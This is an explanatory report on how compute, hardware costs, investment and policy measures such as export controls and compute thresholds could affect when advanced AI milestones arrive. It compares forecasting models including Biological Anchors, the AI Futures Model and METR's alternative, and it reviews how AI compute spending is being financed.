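# How policy, hardware costs and investment could change when advanced AI arrives

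## How do compute, cost and policy affect when advanced AI arrives?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from the research group Epoch AI, developers have multiplied the compute they use for their largest models by four or five every year since 2010. The models have become more capable as compute has grown. Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability therefore start with how much compute developers will have, what they will pay for it, and how much ability they will get from it.

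Governments and companies can change how much compute is available, what it costs and how it is used. Export controls keep advanced chips out of some countries. Subsidies, tariffs, building permits and power rules affect what a data center costs and how soon it opens. Laws and treaties can limit how large a model anyone trains, and a company can decide to put less of its compute into research. Some of these measures aim to bring advanced AI sooner, or to bring it to one country first. Others aim at pacing, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A week earlier, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to build tools for pacing.

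Researchers also need ideas and data, but forecasters put compute first. Epoch AI argues that the most important ideas were general methods for using more compute, and that data limits progress less because developers can still draw on public text and other material and can use compute to generate more. This is plausible, but Epoch AI admits that nobody knows how much compute it takes to match a skilled human at every mental task, or whether some further invention has to come first. Forecasters can project how much compute developers will have in a given year much better than what the resulting models will be able to do.

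### What developers use compute for

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. The exact definition matters because some laws attach a duty or a ban to a number of FLOP, known as a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the European Union's legal definition as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second, but the compute used in a training run is the total FLOP across all the chips over the whole run. Companies often count chip-hours instead, and convert different chips into the equivalent of one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100.

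Training compute is the compute used to train one model. Research compute includes training and the experiments developers run to find out what works. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions, mostly for customers. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on other research compute whose cost is spread over several years, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that final training runs, which produce the models customers use, made up a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A rule about the size of a single training run can therefore leave most of a developer's research unaffected.

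Research and inference have also become harder to separate, because companies now run their own models to write code and generate training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts this inference as research. In its example of a company's accounts, 64 percent of compute goes to making models more capable and 19 percent to serving customers.

### From dollars to effective compute

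A developer's compute depends on its budget and on price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecasting model, multiplies the two. Its dates are outdated, but its method still applies. Epoch AI assumed a $5,000 chip that would deliver 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar of its price over its working life, and estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million. Multiplying these figures gives about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's separate figure for the largest run at that time.

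Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. OpenAI used the same amount of compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and the small model gpt-oss-20b five years later, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this example and adds that "algorithmic" is a bit of a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better training data.

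Effective compute puts the pieces together. It is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since a chosen base year. A developer who trains with 10 times the compute of the base year, using methods 3 times as efficient, has 30 times the effective compute. Year on year, the accounting is:

*growth of effective compute = growth of spending × growth of price-performance × algorithmic progress*

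Each term is a yearly factor, so 2 means a doubling. Figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) allow a rough check on the hardware part. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year. This is close to the 5-fold growth that Epoch AI measures, although the series cover different years.

The algorithmic term is harder to measure. Saying that a new method is worth three times the compute requires deciding what counts as equal performance, and different measures of performance give different answers. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task (by how long a skilled human takes) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledged in August 2026 that effective compute can't be defined without such a measure, and called the idea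 that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Forecasters still use effective compute because it lets them combine hardware and software progress in a single unit.

### The milestones

"Advanced AI" is too vague to put a date on, so forecasters define milestones. One of the broadest is transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines as AI that, if widely deployed, would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

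The AI Futures Project uses a series of narrower milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an earlier account of the group's model, gives a more exact test. If the AI were placed in a company of that time and given 5 percent of the company's compute, it would have to get as much coding done alone as the human coders would alone.

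The next stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also replace all of the company's human AI researchers. Besides coding ability, it needs what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The standard is a company in which every researcher has the taste of the best one.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. A system meets this standard if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of the jobs that Americans do remotely. Superintelligence is a higher level of capability, at which AI is far better than even the best humans at nearly all mental work.

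Dates for different milestones are not interchangeable. Two forecasters who agree about everything can give dates many years apart if one is predicting the Automated Coder and the other transformative AI, because the Automated Coder needs only one skill inside one company, while transformative AI needs the rest of the economy to be able to change.

### Which policies act on which factor

Larsen and Dean argue that a proposal to slow AI development will work only if it reduces one of the inputs or makes developers use them less efficiently. Breaking development down this way shows how each kind of policy could affect it.

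Subsidies and cheap loans raise spending, while permit and power rules determine how quickly developers can turn money into running data centers. Investors matter here at least as much as officials do. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to making AI more capable, so the company can spend as much as before, but less of the spending counts toward the next model.

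Tariffs and export controls act mainly on price-performance. A tariff at a constant rate raises chip prices once, but price-performance then keeps improving at its previous pace. An export control that bars each new generation of chips slows that improvement for buyers in the target country for as long as the control holds. Compute thresholds in a law or treaty directly limit training compute, which is the product of price-performance and spending.

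Limits on research act on algorithmic progress. A research compute cap does so too, since it leaves fewer chips for experiments. So does a waiting period, a required gap between training a model and using it for AI research, but its effect is smaller than it may appear: as Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out, researchers carry on in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

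Any estimate of a delay also needs a baseline date. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so any delay from a pacing policy would be added to its dates.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times more effective compute than developers have today, and that each year spending grows 2.5-fold, price-performance 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The first two rates are somewhat below Epoch AI's latest measurements. The third fits the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which are all near 3 to 4. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of 10, with a range from 2 to 50, though this is the writer's own figure rather than an Epoch AI estimate.

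The product is 10.5, so effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year. The wait is the number of years for which 10.5 has to multiply by itself to reach 1,000:

*wait = log(1,000) ÷ log(10.5) = 2.9 years*

Now change one thing at a time.

| What changes | Yearly growth | Wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.5× | 2.9 years | none |
| Compute halves once, then grows as before | 10.5× | 3.2 years | 3.5 months |
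| Spending stays level for one year, then grows as before | 4.2×, then 10.5× | 3.3 years | 4.7 months |
| Price-performance stops improving | 7.5× | 3.4 years | 5.9 months |
| Spending stops growing for good | 4.2× | 4.8 years | 22.5 months |
| Algorithmic progress stops | 3.5× | 5.5 years | 30.9 months |

A lasting cut in the growth rate of compute delays an AI milestone far more than a one-off loss does. Losing half of all compute delays the milestone by three and a half months, while keeping annual spending flat delays it by almost two years. A one-off loss would have to destroy almost 99 percent of compute, an 82-fold reduction, to cause the same delay as flat spending.

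A one-off loss of compute by a factor of *k* delays a milestone by log(*k*) ÷ log(10.5) years, so the halving causes a 3.5-month delay whether the milestone is near or far. Slower growth causes a longer delay the more compute the milestone still needs. If it needed only 10 times more effective compute, level spending would delay it by 7.5 months. If it needed a million times more, the delay would be 3.75 years. The same policy can therefore have little effect on when a nearby Automated Coder arrives but delay a more distant milestone considerably.

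People debating policy tend to confuse the case in the third line of the table with the one in the fifth. A temporary freeze on spending amounts to a one-off loss, because growth resumes afterwards from a lower base. The delay may be even shorter than 4.7 months if chips or money pile up during the freeze and developers use them all when it ends. Such a stockpile is called a compute overhang.

Slower growth also magnifies the effect of other uncertainties on the arrival date. At 10.5-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date by one year, and a one-off halving of compute delays arrival by three and a half months. If spending stays flat, the same error shifts the forecast date by 1.6 years, and the halving delays arrival by almost six months.

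### Why the factors are not independent

The table assumes that policy could change one of the three factors without affecting the others. This is the weakest part of the example, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model in which algorithmic progress slows in proportion to any slowdown in compute growth. If that rule held exactly in the example, level spending would also slow algorithmic progress, and the wait would be almost 11 years instead of 4.8.

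That is probably too strong. In experiments on small language models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found efficiency gains of up to 3.5-fold from methods that do not depend on large amounts of compute, which suggests that some progress would continue on developers' existing hardware. AI that does research could shorten the wait further, even to less than 4.8 years, if it speeds up the search for better methods without needing many more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this will not happen.

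## How do forecasters turn compute into dates?

The worked example assumed that a milestone needs 1,000 times more effective compute than developers have today. Nobody knows the true figure, so forecasters estimate it from proxies such as the human brain, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, or how much customers pay for it. They then project when developers will have that much compute. Newer methods also account for AI speeding up the research along the way, which can bring the date forward a lot.

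### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, known as Biological Anchors, estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of that time. One estimate starts from the idea that a model as capable as a person might need to do about as much computation as a human brain. The training total then depends on how far ahead the model must plan, because practice on tasks that last weeks uses more compute than practice on tasks that last seconds. A far higher estimate counts all the computation in animal brains over evolution. Cotra weighted several such estimates by plausibility and combined them into one probability distribution. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives its median as 10^35 FLOP, about a trillion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

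Cotra then projected spending on the largest training run, the price of a FLOP, and algorithmic progress, which together give the effective compute available in each future year. The probability that transformative AI is within reach by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the effective compute available that year. If 30 percent of the distribution lay below the amount available in 2040, for example, the probability for 2040 would be 30 percent. Cotra's median was about 2050.

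The much-debated choice of anchors matters less than it seems to. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the most plausible anchor (a brain that plans hours to days ahead) sits near the average, so dropping all the others barely changes the result. Growth rates matter more because they compound over a trillion-fold gap. Closing that gap takes almost 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, but less than 12 years at the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's later data.

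Most of that difference comes from algorithms. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because, she reasoned, researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a task that no model can yet do. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

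In Biological Anchors, policy affects the forecast through spending and hardware prices. A chip tax or a limit on investment lowers the compute projected for each year, which delays the forecast date until the projection reaches the amount required for advanced AI.

### Letting AI speed up the research

Biological Anchors assumes that AI systems don't affect how soon their successors arrive. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson kept Cotra's estimate for AI that can do every job and added an earlier stage, AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value. By Davidson's estimate, getting from that stage to full automation takes between 10 times and a billion times more effective compute, with most of the probability around 10,000 times. The range is wide because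 the comparisons behind it give different results. Differences in brain size between people suggest a gap of less than 10-fold, but GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, and the step from a fifth of all jobs to all of them seems larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Progress speeds up between the two stages for two reasons. First, investors notice what AI can do, and after this "wakeup" spending on compute grows roughly as fast as munitions spending does in wartime. Second, AI takes over research tasks. Davidson divides software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. This adds to research effort, which improves algorithms and so raises effective compute again. Each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, so this feedback loop won't necessarily produce runaway growth.

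The strength of the loop depends on what AI researchers have to wait for. Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation which assumes that, by the time AI can do all the research, doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 4 million researcher-years. A company that has just trained such an AI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the same hardware. The copies would do that much research in about two weeks, which the calculation rounds up to a month.

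This leaves out the experiments, which also need compute. Davidson models such bottlenecks with ρ, a number economists use for how easily one input can replace another. At zero or above, more labor can raise output without limit. Davidson chose −0.5. In the simplest case, where research depends equally on labor and compute, this means unlimited AI labor can raise output at most fourfold unless compute grows too. A policy that limits compute therefore matters much more at −0.5 than at zero, so a forecaster has to choose a value to estimate the policy's effect.

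Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines a compute requirement like Cotra's with research automation like Davidson's, and adds the rest of the economy. As AI does more work, output rises, and investment in compute responds to the returns. Davidson assumes a wakeup in investors' mood, whereas GATE calculates spending from what AI earns. A tax on data centers would therefore lower returns and reduce investment within GATE, while a forecaster using Biological Anchors would have to guess how much investors would cut back. With its median settings, GATE gives a date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

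### Extrapolating the time horizon

By 2025 forecasters had a record of what AI systems could do, which was better evidence than comparisons with brains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. Tasks that take people longer are harder for the models, so METR can fit a curve of success against task length and use it to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, and about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025.

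If the doubling time stays constant, the forecast is simple:

*time horizon after t months = time horizon today × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)*

To get a date, the forecaster has to decide what time horizon the milestone requires. In the forecast that accompanied AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the two main forecasters both began with an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. One thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and the other thought it would need 10 years. At 167 working hours a month, those horizons are about 10 and 16 doublings away, or 45 and 73 months. The results differ by more than two years because the forecasters interpreted the measure differently.

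This calculation has no input for policy. It extends a trend line through calendar time, so the forecast date would stay the same even if chip production stopped tomorrow.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 puts compute back in. To date the Automated Coder, it works as follows:

1. Match the time horizons of past models with estimates of their effective compute, so that the trend runs over effective compute instead of time.
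2. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and extend the trend to find the effective compute that goes with it.
3. Set how the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute. The share has to fit the speed-up that programmers get from AI today and reach 100 percent at the required level.
4. Simulate the company's research. Human and AI coders, together with compute for experiments, produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, and the next step starts from there.
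5. Record when effective compute reaches the requirement. Repeat many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

After the Automated Coder, the main driver is research taste. AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas get harder to find. In 38 percent of simulations using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, taste improves fast enough that each doubling of research speed would come sooner than the last, even without more compute or coding. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before.

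Small changes to the inputs can move the dates a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median arrival date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the shift came from new measurements, which led him to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

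Policy affects the forecast through the amount of compute available over time, which the forecaster supplies. Early versions of the model applied each new algorithm as soon as researchers found it. Since August 2026, the model has simulated the training run that a developer needs before an improvement takes effect. This makes very fast progress less likely in the model and lets the AI Futures Project estimate what happens when a policy takes away compute.

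### Does the trend grow faster than exponentially?

In an exponential trend every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. The AI 2027 forecast gave roughly equal weight to this and to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, *n* doublings on the faster curve take 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. Leaving aside any speed-up from AI doing research, the two curves give these waits:

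| Time horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

On the faster curve, requiring a time horizon of 1.5 months or 10 years makes little difference to the forecast date, because even an infinite time horizon is less than four years away. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, mainly criticizes this property. The curve reaches infinity at the same moment wherever it starts, so a forecaster could begin with a time horizon of a nanosecond, require a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before 2030. The AI Futures Project had also treated the 10 percent as certain, although it was one of the most influential inputs.

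METR's 11 data points could not settle the matter either. titotal closely fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One curve predicted that by 2030 AI could complete projects of any length, and the other predicted projects that take a few months. The recent acceleration might also have been a one-off gain from training models to act as agents. And long projects could be harder for AI than the AI Futures Project supposed, because models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones.

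The AI Futures Project replied with two arguments. The first is that METR measures a task by how long it takes a human, so an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length may have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the time horizon has to reach infinity at a finite point, which an exponential never does. The second is that later doublings should be easier. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more skill at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, which carries over from one long task to another.

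The group also responded to the nanosecond example. It argued that an AI with a much shorter time horizon would be on an earlier, slower part of the curve, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also make the first doubling take longer. It agreed with titotal about the two fitted curves.

The AI Futures Project and titotal disagree partly about what a time horizon is. To titotal, an infinite time horizon is absurd because it describes a task that would take a person forever. The AI Futures Project takes it to mean only that the AI can do any task people can do, however long it takes them. This is closer to how METR measures time horizons, and under this definition the trend probably does bend upward eventually, but the argument doesn't show when. Lifland guesses that the bend becomes substantial at time horizons somewhere between weeks and months of work, an intuition based on personal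 experience with coding projects.

The date depends heavily on that intuition. When Kokotajlo replaced the faster curve in the December 2025 model with an exponential and left the other inputs alone, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one input could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049.

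titotal also found an outright error. The AI 2027 model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, about 1.1 at the start of the simulation. Run backwards to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. The AI Futures Project corrected this by calculating growth in the excess over 1 instead of in the multiplier itself, which moved its median back by about nine months.

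### Coding speed-up and revenue as anchors

The group's preferred method is now based on the same quantity, the excess over 1. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

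One uses coding speed-up, or uplift: how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the part that grows is the excess over 1. A simple version of the method needs only three numbers, here with Kokotajlo's estimates:

- the speed-up today: 2x
- the time in which the excess over 1 doubles: 5 months
- the speed-up at which AI counts as an Automated Coder: 20x

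The excess is 1 today and has to reach 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at 5 months each. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 32x needed instead of 20x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
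| Speed-up today is 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04x | 44 months | spring 2030 |

The required speed-up is the hardest of the three to know, but it affects the forecast date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, whereas going from 1.5 months of work to 10 years adds more than two years on the exponential time-horizon trend.

The estimate of today's speed-up is the weak point. The last two rows of the table use real estimates. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speed-up. Their answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x doubled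 about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model in the survey was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months after giving weight to colleagues who expected slower growth.

The full AI Futures Model includes compute, which is not among the three numbers. In that model, the speed-up and its doubling time determine how coding automation rises with effective compute, and the requirement for an Automated Coder follows from that curve. With less compute, the speed-up then grows more slowly.

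The other new anchor for the forecast is revenue. The leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown about 10-fold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Because revenue is tied to capability instead of to the calendar, a slowdown in data-center construction can delay the predicted date. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

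With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three anchors give almost the same date for the Automated Coder. He takes this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three and already had a view about the answer, even if he didn't work out the results in advance.

By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's contribution at 1.7x. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, that pace had a less than 4 percent chance. They kept the model but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new pace, so the resulting forecast rests on combinations of inputs that they had thought unlikely three months earlier.

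### A model without time horizons

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR built an alternative with eight, which uses neither time horizons nor a separate measure of research taste. It has three parts:

*research output = (human staff ÷ share of tasks not yet automated)^α × compute^ζ*

*growth of software efficiency = research output ÷ efficiency^β*

*share of tasks automated = an S-shaped function of the logarithm of effective compute*

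In the first line, people are the bottleneck. When AI can do half of the tasks, the staff concentrate on the other half and finish the work twice as fast, and when it can do 99 percent, they finish 100 times as fast. The exponent α reduces this gain, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns. In the second line, β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The third line replaces the time horizon with a direct guess that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. METR assumes that the share never quite reaches 100 percent, and the median simulation passes 99 percent in 2032.

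Compute enters METR's model twice, as an input to experiments and as part of the effective compute that determines how much AI can automate. METR's ranges imply that ζ is between about 0.5 and 0.9, so halving a developer's compute would immediately cut research output by 30 to 46 percent. Automation would then also fall behind, slowing research further. METR's date depends most on β and on how much additional effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. METR had little data on either and describes its values as educated guesses.

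### What the methods hold fixed

The extended time-horizon trend and the three-number calculation both assume a fixed pace of progress. To predict the effect of a compute limit, a forecaster using either one has to estimate separately how much the limit lengthens the doubling time, which is most of the question. Biological Anchors lets compute change but assumes that algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on it. It will therefore underestimate the delay from a chip shortage if researchers need those chips to find better algorithms.

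In the AI Futures Model and METR's alternative, algorithmic progress responds to compute, but the forecaster sets the path of compute in advance. Investment therefore can't rise when AI starts to pay off, or fall when a new rule makes it less profitable, as it can in GATE. The AI Futures Model also leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, which Davidson included, and assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms.

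All of the compute-based models place AI on a single scale, so in them enough effective compute always brings the next milestone. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect advanced AI to arrive late usually dispute this for the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. They argue that outside factors slow this step, such as the time needed to collect data from fields other than AI research, which faster AI research may do little to shorten. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't take a side. If it exists, a policy that delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by a year could delay the later milestone by much less, because data collection can continue in the meantime.

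The AI Futures Project's current dates leave out deliberate slowdowns, but before August 2026 its forecasters had not agreed on whether to exclude them. Some of their older dates may already allow for government intervention, so adding a policy's delay to one of those dates could count the same slowdown twice.

To estimate a policy's effect, a forecaster runs a model with and without the policy and compares the dates. Some errors largely cancel out. If the estimate of required compute is too low, for example, both dates are too early, but the delay caused by a one-off loss of compute stays about the same. A wrong assumption about how much research depends on compute doesn't cancel out, because it changes only the run with the policy.

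## How fast is spending on AI compute growing, and how long can it last?

In both the AI Futures Model and METR's alternative, the forecaster has to supply a projection of future compute. Leading AI companies now triple or quadruple their compute spending every year. They can probably continue until sometime between 2028 and 2030 by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the whole industry's.

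### Growth rates that people confuse

Epoch AI tracks several quantities that commentators tend to treat as one trend:

| What is growing | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips installed | 3.3× | since 2022 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | estimate of November 2026 |
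| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | estimate of November 2026 |
| Capital spending of the five largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 2023 to early 2026 |

Epoch AI's growth rate for installed chips is higher than its growth rate for sales because the average includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, installed capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

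Compute normally grows faster than spending because chips get cheaper. In 2025 the cloud companies' capital spending rose about 70 percent while the world's AI computing power tripled. But by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent, so part of the increase in renters' bills that year went to higher prices rather than more compute. Anthropic's bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

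OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their compute faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, they would reach that share in three years.

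After that, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to sustain the quadrupling, even with cheaper chips. Just doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 to $740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion at Meta. Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon's third-quarter total, for example, includes almost $28 billion outside its cloud business.

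Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald considers combined spending of $1 trillion likely unless governments or companies slow AI development. Financial analysts have underestimated this spending before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

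Until recently, these companies could pay for all of this spending from the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle grew 70 percent a year from 2023 to early 2026, while operating cash flow grew 23 percent. On those trends, their combined spending would exceed their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year. Both reached it sooner, according to Fitzgerald's figures, which show that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, although Google's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a fine and a large purchase of inventory.

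Borrowing covers a growing share of this spending. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the five companies issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, equal to about a third of their capital spending. They issued nearly $200 billion more in the first half of 2026. Capital spending in that period was about $305 billion excluding Oracle, so new debt probably equaled more than half of the five companies' capital spending, though companies don't necessarily spend borrowed money at once. The Decoder reported that Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares.

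Counting other borrowers, AI-related debt issued in 2026 had reached $599 billion by late November, or over $680 billion on a separate Federal Reserve measure, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The companies also keep more than $3 trillion in leases and guarantees off their balance sheets, according to a Federal Reserve count cited in Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026).

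Suppliers contribute mainly by guaranteeing their customers' payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows one such deal, for over a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips:

1. Anthropic promises to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips in about 16 stages as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic.
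3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, but at 8.5 percent interest instead of the 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. A similar arrangement for the data centers, backed by Google, raised another $15.2 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But Anthropic is a favorable case, since its revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and lenders haven't yet seen such a deal go through a downturn. Brill (2026), a bond investor, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI.

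### The lead-time argument

In October 2025 Epoch AI published an argument that compute growth would soon slow. Nobody knows what a much larger amount of compute will earn, so investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and look at the returns before paying for more. Each round also takes longer than the last, because larger investments need things that take longer to build:

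| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

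Lead time is the time from planning an AI project to releasing the model. Raising spending from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases and adds four to five years to the lead time, so Epoch AI uses the rule that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

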